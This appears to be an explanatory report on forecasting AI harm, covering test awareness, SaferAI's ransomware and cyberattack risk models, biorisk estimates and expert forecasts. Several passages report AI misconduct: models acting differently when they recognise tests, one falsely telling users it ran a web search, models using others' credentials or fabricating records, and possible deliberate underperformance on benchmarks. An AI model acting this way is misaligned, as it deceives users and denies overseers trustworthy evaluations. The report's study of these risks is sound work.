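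Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% in real use. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with only 23% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only roughly, but the result means a forecaster can't simply add a safety margin in one direction.

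Developers do not yet publish enough to allow a better correction. Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic has also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

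More test queries do not remove this error. Suppose a model recognises 99% of 3,000 test queries as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 30 queries provide information about its behaviour in use, so if the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. This is a worst case, but it would take a hundred times as many equally recognisable queries to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

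More realistic tests should help. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. Replays are harder to make convincing when a model uses tools, because someone has to simulate the tools' output. OpenAI warns that models can notice inconsistencies in that output. Later models may also recognize as artificial a test that seemed real to earlier ones.

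### From frequency to damage

Even a perfect forecast of this kind predicts only how often a behaviour will occur. The 21-fold error in OpenAI's study concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and tells the user that it ran a web search. GPT-5.4 did this about 35 times per 100,000 conversations, or 350,000 times in a billion. Most users affected probably lost nothing, but the same rate would be disastrous if the behaviour were deleting a company's records. Estimating expected harm therefore also requires knowing the damage per occurrence and, for misuse, how much a harmful answer helps someone cause harm.

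Developers often have examples of the most serious behaviours but don't know how frequently they occur. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for failures, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that these audits do not show how often such failures happen in real use, because the results depend on the auditors' access and resources.

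## Causal models that convert benchmark scores into expected harm

A causal risk model links test results to damage. An analyst lists the events that must happen for harm to occur, estimates a probability or quantity for each, and multiplies them. The most detailed public example for AI comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, which published a six-step method in December 2025 with models of nine kinds of cyberattack. It had tested the central idea earlier that year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, to estimate a probability. The researchers found the approach promising enough to develop further.

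### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

Murray and colleagues first chose which attack scenarios to model. They defined each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack, and existing lists of each gave 560 combinations. They narrowed these to nine by dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and prioritising attacks that have been common and that AI seemed likely to help with. This selection favours familiar attacks over ones that only AI would make possible, but they expected those new attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following year.

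The second step applies the expected-harm formula to each scenario, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. It also splits the probability of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives hackers pursue during an attack. The model includes a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. The probability of success is easier to estimate for narrow stages, and they show where defences matter most, but the model then covers one route in detail and leaves out others an attacker might take.

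The third step sets the baseline risk. Murray and colleagues publish the full working for one scenario, in which groups of about ten professional criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assume ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Nine stages could fail, and their most likely success rates multiply to

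0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in repairs and lost business. Ransom adds $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The baseline for this scenario is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The evidence for the individual stages is thin. The stage with a 50% success rate has a 90% range from 20% to 90%, and changing that rate alone to the low or high end would change the total to $41 million or $184 million. The researchers checked the ransom part against outside data. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, it comes to about $600 million a year, while the analysis firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. This comparison supports the order of magnitude of the product but not the individual factors, since doubling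 the number of attempts and halving the success rate would give the same total.

They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong numbers. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. The researchers had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, which the reviewer thought was "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. A reviewer could easily miss a moderate error in a single probability.

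### From a benchmark score to uplift

For the fourth step, the choice of risk indicators, the researchers reviewed two dozen hacking benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty and that existing models had not yet mastered. They chose Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. Neither tests skill at deceiving people, but the researchers had to link every factor that AI might change to one of the two. They therefore linked the probability that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench, which they admit is not ideal for the purpose.

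Converting a score into a level of ability is also rough. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. An attacker who needs just one way in may care more about a hard task the model sometimes solves than about easy ones it always solves.

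The fifth step is to estimate uplift. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a Delphi study of the ransomware scenario. For each factor, they considered five AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task it could reliably solve. For each system, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they estimated again. With ten factors, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates.

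The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals. Others replied that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, citing LockBit, a well-known gang that asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also debated whether groups that could attack more often would want to, given the risk of drawing attention. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for all five levels of ability.

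A study like this can take a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instead prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates

The sixth step combines everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here the arrows lead from the two benchmark scores to the factors, so a higher score changes the whole forecast. The probability that an attack succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

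P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means success at stage i, B is the benchmark score and the vertical bar means "given". Each term mentions only the stage before it, because an attacker who has got that far must have passed all the earlier ones. Some stages offer a choice of methods. If one method works 40% of the time and another 30%, and the attacker can try both independently, the stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. If the attacker needs both to work, the figure is 12%.

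The researchers turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the ransomware scenario). Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves the correlation between estimates, since people who think AI is very useful tend to give high estimates for every factor. The spread of the results represents epistemic uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm would vary from year to year.

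The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which allow a rough comparison of the factors. The table gives their most likely values for the best models in late 2025 and for an AI that saturates both benchmarks.

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
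| Chance that an attempt succeeds (product of the stages) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success, including ransom | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of these values, per year | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

These products show where the increase comes from, but they are not the simulation's output. The simulation's most likely total is $103 million for late-2025 AI (90% range: $8.8 million to $1.75 billion) and $196 million for saturated benchmarks ($30 million to $2.9 billion). The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range overlaps most of the second.

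The most likely totals are much lower than the products because several stages could be far harder than the experts' best guesses but not much easier. In the simulation, the most likely chance of a successful attack with late-2025 AI is 1.6%, while multiplying the most likely value of each stage gives 11%. Multiplying best guesses can therefore give a poor estimate of the total, even if every guess is reasonable.

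The experts estimate an average and their uncertainty about it, but few people can judge intuitively how much a very rare, very expensive attack should add to that average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates these tail risks and recommend modelling them separately.

### How errors multiply

A wide range is hard to avoid when a forecast multiplies several uncertain numbers. Take an invented forecast of $100 million a year that is the product of five factors, each with a 90% range from half to double its best guess. If the errors are unrelated, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel out. If they share a cause, such as a general overestimate of AI, they will add up. When the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the 90% range runs from $100 million divided by R to $100 million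 times R, where

R = 2^√(5 + 20ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $21 million to $470 million | $156 million |
| 0.5 | $7 million to $1.5 billion | $380 million |
| 1 | $3 million to $3.2 billion | $920 million |

Correlation widens the range and raises the mean, because the high outcomes grow by far more dollars than the low ones shrink. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent will therefore underestimate both the expected harm and the uncertainty. Small biases in the same direction also compound, so overestimating each of five factors by 20% makes their product about 2.5 times the true value.

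Correlation between the stages of an attack has a similar effect. Suppose half of all firms have strong defences, and an attacker passes each of five stages 30% of the time. The other half have weak defences, and the rate is 90%. The average rate at each stage is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. But the average chance of success across all firms is (0.3⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2, or about 30%, nearly four times as high. Almost all of that comes from the firms with weak defences. Multiplying average rates also gave too low a figure in Active Site's laboratory trial.

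SaferAI's conditional questions avoid this error if experts answer them as intended. An attacker who has passed the first stage is probably inside a firm with weak defences, so the correct answers in this example are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, which multiply to 30%. An expert who pictures an average firm at every stage will answer 60% each time. It is hard to tell from the numbers which kind of firm an expert had in mind.

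### What the nine models found

The models cover attackers from lone amateurs to the most capable state agencies. This is how expected harm changed between the baseline and late-2025 AI:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Diverting invoice payments | Up, by the largest factor |
| One to three people | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | Up |
| One to three people | Stealing login details to sell | Up |
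| Professional group | Overloading online services | Up |
| Professional group | Ransomware against smaller firms | Up |
| Professional group | Ransomware against large firms | Down |
| Leading state agency | Disrupting a regional electricity network | Up |
| Leading state agency | Disrupting a large electricity network | Up |
| Top state agency | Stealing defence secrets | Down |

Expected harm was higher still with an AI that saturates both benchmarks. In the simulated experts' estimates for the large electricity network, late-2025 models could not help much with the most sophisticated parts of the attack, but a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the estimates for an AI that saturates the benchmarks may now be more relevant.

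The two falls are partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. The experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if AI is useful. In an invented example, the baseline number of attempts has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 300, which gives a PERT mean of (10 + 80 + 300) / 6 = 65. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help a little answers 15, 25 and 50, which gives a mean of 27.5. Expected harm more than halves even though the most likely value has risen by a quarter. The same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

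To find out which factors mattered most, the researchers compared the logarithms of the increases. If the number of attackers doubles and the success rate quadruples, the total rises eightfold, and on this scale the success rate accounts for two thirds of the rise, because 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³. No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios. In the data-theft scenario, for example, late-2025 AI greatly increased the number of attacks but did not raise the success rate. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers also checked whether AI would let criminals move on to bigger victims. They found no sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking large firms hardly changed.

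All nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while neglecting tail risk and using an out-of-date BountyBench leaderboard lower them. The net effect is unknown.

### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware attack on smaller firms is the only scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated. Their estimates of the probability of passing each stage differed by only 6% on average and 15% at most. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 70% lower, the total is 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure. Smaller gaps can also have a large effect on the total. In some cases, the human experts'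 estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

The human estimates may still be wrong, since nobody has outcomes to score them against. Their average lies above the 75th percentile of their distribution, so a minority of very high values raises it. Experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert should usually give a wider range when their best guess is further from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

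The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. Unlike the human experts, they were not consistently more uncertain about more capable AI, although forecasts about systems that do not yet exist should be less certain.

Eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts for their uplift estimates, so a tenfold gap in the only scenario with a comparison is a serious weakness. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, but the two artificial falls show that comparisons can also be wrong. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to base proposals for common safety thresholds on the method.

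### Asking for the total instead

It might be more accurate to skip the components and ask experts how much harm a given AI system will cause in a year. An expert who knows the system well can allow for effects that the chain leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, the easiest targets run out, firms that lose too much money improve their defences, and governments step in if losses become very large. Critics also argue that splitting the estimate into components can hide disagreement. Experts who agree on every component but not on the total must disagree about how the components fit together, and the organisers' choice of structure conceals this.

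SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. They add that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell real disagreement from misunderstanding, and that defenders could not use a single total to decide which stage of an attack to work on. The researchers cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people made better estimates by breaking a problem down, though they accept that these findings may not apply to AI risk. They also concede that the accuracy gained by estimating components separately may be lost when the model combines them, and they would like to estimate the total both ways and compare the results.

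The reply makes a good case that components help explain risk, but it doesn't show that they give a more accurate total. The ransomware results partly support the critics. Human and simulated experts largely agreed on the narrow technical questions, and most of the gap in the total came from the quantities. The quantities depend most on how criminals and victims react to each other, and the hacking benchmarks provide the least information about them. One fair test would be to randomly assign experts to forecast next year's losses from a common type of fraud, either directly or by components, and score both groups when the figures come out.

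A third approach is to estimate the cost of an attack. A team at Google DeepMind used more than 12,000 real incidents to find out what attackers do, identified the stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of each. A fall in cost can be easier to relate to the number of attackers than a rise in success rate, because cost directly affects whether an attack is worthwhile. But estimating cost requires putting time, money and expertise on a single scale, which is why Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities.

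### From laboratory results to epidemics

Biological attacks are too rare for yearly statistics to provide a baseline, so models of them use fewer, broader steps. Righetti's GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) combines historical cases, expert elicitation and reference classes in a simple model. The model starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

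The answer depends heavily on how many of them could do it without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person with this level of training tries every ten years, and that anyone able to make the virus causes an epidemic one time in ten. If AI raises the share who are able from 1% to 11%, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. If it raises the share from 20% to 30%, the probability rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The absolute increase is 0.1 percentage points in both cases, but a headline writer could call the first an elevenfold rise and the second a 50% rise.

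Active Site's trial comes closest to measuring this input, though it used a virus that is probably simpler to make than influenza. It found no such increase, but it could not quite rule out a rise of ten percentage points, because the top of its confidence interval was 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%.

Lone novices are also only one source of biological risk. The forecasters who predicted that trial's results expected that even a fivefold uplift among novices would little more than double the total risk. An analyst should therefore add the result of a conversion like Righetti's to estimates for the other sources, not apply its multiplier to the total.

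Righetti's model requires less guesswork than SaferAI's because it starts from people's measured performance rather than a benchmark score that experts have to interpret. Uplift studies are slow, but the model shows in advance what a result would imply, so a government can decide how to respond before anyone has run the study. John Halstead and Righetti have applied the same kind of reasoning to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another.

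### The nuclear precedent

These methods come from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and other dangerous systems. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a loss of power, and follows each possible sequence of events to its outcome. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. SaferAI's chain of stages is a simple fault tree, with the attacker's success in place of the disaster.

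American regulators once relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. By 1966 experts had realised that a melting core could break through them, so regulators had to show that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first full study of how likely they were. Its probabilities drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But the study also found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, later in 1979, began with such faults. WASH-1400 was therefore useful for ranking causes while its totals were still in dispute, and SaferAI hopes its own first models will be useful in the same way.

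Regulators later set numerical limits. The nuclear commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can support such figures partly by testing parts, since a failure rate of one in 1,000 pump starts can be measured in a reasonable time. Where data are missing, they also rely on expert judgement, as SaferAI does. AI risk differs from pump failure because attackers look for weak points and the release of a new model can change the rate of harm.

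Some researchers therefore use a less precise version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI. In their 2025 adaptation, Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but a safeguard that halved a risk might leave it in the same band.

Nuclear engineers also learned to look for common causes, single events that disable several safeguards at once. If a plant has two backup generators that each fail once in 100 emergencies, both should fail once in 10,000. But if both are in a basement that floods in one emergency out of 1,000, they will fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and adding a third generator there would hardly help. Murray and colleagues identify a similar weakness in AI risk models. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores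 will be too low, and so will every uplift estimate that depends on them.

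## Forecasts of harm conditional on AI progress

Forecasters can also skip the chain of factors and estimate the total probability of harm twice, first supposing that AI reaches a stated level of capability and then supposing that it doesn't. The gap between the two answers is a rough measure of how much they think the capability matters. For harm H and capability C, the answers should fit together as

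P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

This split helps to locate disagreements. Two people who put the overall risk at 1% and 4% may agree on both conditional probabilities and differ only over how likely the capability is. If so, data on AI progress will eventually resolve their disagreement. Once C has happened, P(C) is 1, so each forecaster's estimate of the overall risk should move to the P(H | C) they gave earlier, unless they have learned other relevant information.

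### Epidemics and a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The researchers then described 13 results that language models might achieve by early 2026 and asked for the probability again under each. These are some of the median expert's answers:

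| Condition | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The institute's 0.3% baseline is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI contributes to the harm and is not the risk without AI. By the formula above, 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the test result are compatible only if that result had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time (0.3 / 1.5). The respondents did think it unlikely, since most expected the result after 2030.

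The second condition produced a lower figure than the first, which is odd because a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus sounds more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI would also help trained scientists, or the difference may be noise in the medians. Either way, they probably relied more on a general impression of dangerous AI than on careful distinctions between abilities.

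The safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They include keeping the best models proprietary, protecting them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening in the United States was largely voluntary for decades, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, and the last two administrations have only begun to change this. The 0.4% is therefore a forecast of the risk if the safeguards were in place, not of the current risk.

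The forecast of the test result proved wrong within months of the survey. In April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams of virologists. Models had probably also met another of the conditions, by giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. The test result was only months away, so an error of more than five years suggests that many respondents misjudged what existing models could do, as well as the speed of later progress.

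### Whether forecasters revised as they said they would

If the experts' conditional answers were reliable, their median for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5% once they heard about o3. The institute does not appear to have published a follow-up with the same experts. The closest substitute is the survey about Active Site's laboratory trial, which began in August 2025 or later. Parry and colleagues found that its respondents also started from a median of 0.3%, even though they were asked about a slightly wider range of outbreaks.

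These were different people, and their answers varied so widely that two groups of this size could easily have different medians by chance. Some may not have known about the virology result. The result may also have changed what experts thought the test measured. An expert who had assumed that only a superb laboratory adviser could match the virologists might have seen o3 do it, noticed no sudden change in the world, and concluded that the test was a poor guide to danger. That would be sensible, but it would mean that the 1.5% was a forecast for a more dangerous AI than the one that met the condition.

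The trial's survey questioned the same people twice, and their median fell slightly once they knew the result. But the conditional answers that Parry and colleagues report are about a future repeat of the trial with newer models, so those answers can't show whether anyone responded to the actual result as they had planned to.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people are bad at predicting their own revisions. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked students for the probability that Bill Clinton had won or lost various swing states in the 1992 presidential election. The average answer was 64% among students who first saw the real result in another state, 53% among those who only supposed that result, and 51% among those who had no such information. Learning a result therefore moved estimates much more than supposing it did. In two further experiments with cards, students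 who had seen part of a card were more accurate than those who only supposed it, in 16 of 20 matched pairs each time.

The groups had only 20 students each, and estimating the odds of an old election is very different from assessing the risk of an epidemic. If the finding does carry over, forecasters would be likely to revise by more than they said they would. The biological survey results are weak evidence of the opposite, so there is no obvious way to correct a conditional forecast for this problem.

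A better test would follow the same forecasters until the conditions in their forecasts resolve. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) propose to do this from 2030 for a set of questions on AI and human extinction. They also scored how useful each question is by combining the size of the revision a forecaster expects with the probability of the event that would cause it. A question scores low if it concerns an event that would change a forecaster's mind completely but almost certainly won't happen.

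Eight superforecasters rated questions about concrete harm as the most informative. A question about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response scored 6.3% of the maximum possible for informativeness, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test. Experts who were worried about AI put more weight on questions about advanced capabilities and on whether developers had made AI safe, so a capability milestone can matter a great deal to them and very little to the superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that one of the top questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters.

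### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The largest recent exercise of this kind is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities, with the panel's unconditional figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

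| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is about twelve. The ratio probably falls after 2030 because the scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for that year. AI in the slow scenario could catch up in the 2030s, so by 2050 that world may also have had dangerous AI for many years. The 2030 ratio is also the least stable of the three. It would be five if the median expert had answered 0.2% instead of 0.08% for the slow scenario, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The absolute gap is smallest in 2030, at 0.92 percentage points, compared with four in 2050 and eight in 2100.

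The conditional forecasts fit the unconditional ones fairly well. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% by 2050, which matches the panel's unconditional forecast. Matching the forecasts for 2030 and 2100 would require a 24% and a 38% chance of rapid progress, respectively. The panel's scenarios also include moderate progress, so the true probabilities must differ, and medians of many people's forecasts need not add up in this way.

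Readers who expect faster progress can substitute their own probability for the rapid scenario. At 60%, the risk by 2050 is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. This assumes that they mean the same thing by "rapid" as the panel did, which is hard to ensure. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had earlier given the slow scenario a 28% chance, but a critic objected that its members had only judged which scenario would match reality best. A scenario could be the best match and still differ from reality in ways that matter for risk.

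The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median is 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%. Dividing the 2% risk from AI by 30% suggests a total of nearly 7%, so the risk from other causes is about 5% in both scenarios. This figure is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts do not seem to expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from nuclear war or natural pandemics.

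Experts and superforecasters think smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it comes by 2031 and an even chance it comes by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Unlike the forecasts for 2100, these can start to be checked against events within a few years.

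### Cybercrime losses

The panel's forecasts of the losses that victims report to the FBI are even easier to check. The last column below shows what those losses would be if they kept growing by 27% a year, as they did from 2022 to 2025.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Past growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
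| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

By 2031, the median expert expects losses to be 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. But both forecasts imply slower growth than the trend, at about 22% a year with rapid progress and 14% with slow progress. The experts also give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more with rapid progress. Growth may well slow as the totals get larger, though the experts may also have anchored on recent figures.

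The forecasts in the 2026 row already differ by $6 billion between scenarios, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and almost half of 2026 had passed when the survey closed. Progress after 2026 can't explain this gap, but very fast progress in the second half of 2026 might explain part of it. The rest makes sense only if forecasters treated the scenarios as evidence about current AI, since anyone told that AI will be superhuman by 2030 should also suspect that the tools criminals have today are better than they look.

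### Conditional differences and causal effects

That inference is legitimate in a forecast, but it does not show the effect of AI progress. A conditional probability describes the futures in which something happens, along with everything else that tends to be true of those futures. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs a causal estimate, which describes what would change if AI progress were different and the rest of the situation were the same.

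An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that an arms race between states makes both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely, but that the pace of progress makes no difference to the risk:

| | Share of futures | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe at either pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 25% | 80% | 8% |
| No arms race | 75% | 20% | 1% |

Rapid progress occurs in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of futures with an arms race and 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% without one. The probability of catastrophe given rapid progress is therefore

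(20 × 8% + 15 × 1%) / 35 = 5%

and the same calculation for slow progress gives (5 × 8% + 60 × 1%) / 65, or about 1.5%. Forecasters who understood this world perfectly would report a risk more than three times as high under rapid progress. Yet a government that slowed progress without ending the race would achieve nothing. The causal estimate uses the same mix of futures for both speeds, and comes to 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1% = 2.75% for each.

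The panel's 2050 forecasts of 5% and 1% could reflect some of this. Most people who worry about rapid progress also argue that it would raise the risk directly, and the panel's members wrote that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The fivefold ratio probably includes a real effect, but the medians don't show how much of the ratio that effect accounts for. The institute claims only to have partially identified the additional risk from rapid progress.

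The bias can also go in the opposite direction, with some of the harm from fast progress counted towards the slow scenario. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 would probably halt AI development, and forecasters looking back from 2030 might class that future as slow. Milder warning events could have a similar effect, since the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

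The forecasts about safeguards against epidemics have the same weakness. A country that makes DNA screening compulsory probably takes biological risk seriously in other ways, for example by monitoring for outbreaks. Part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may reflect those other precautions, which the screening law would not produce by itself.

Whether AI progress causes these gaps matters even more when forecasters also apply the method to AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the panel's tenth wave forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. A four-point rise in the chance of losing 800 million people comes to 32 million expected deaths, about as many as would be prevented in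 28 years by that difference of 1.15 million deaths a year. The comparison omits other benefits, such as an American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years instead of 85. It would also be meaningless if either gap came mainly from other features of a world with rapid progress, rather than from the progress itself.

Causal models avoid this problem in principle, because the analyst changes only the inputs that AI affects. In Righetti's GovAI model of lone terrorists, AI that can coach people through both the laboratory work and planning an attack raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. These six- to sevenfold increases are not far from the four- to fivefold increases in the 2025 survey, although that survey covered epidemics from every human cause. The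 agreement is mildly reassuring, but less so because Righetti drew on a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run.

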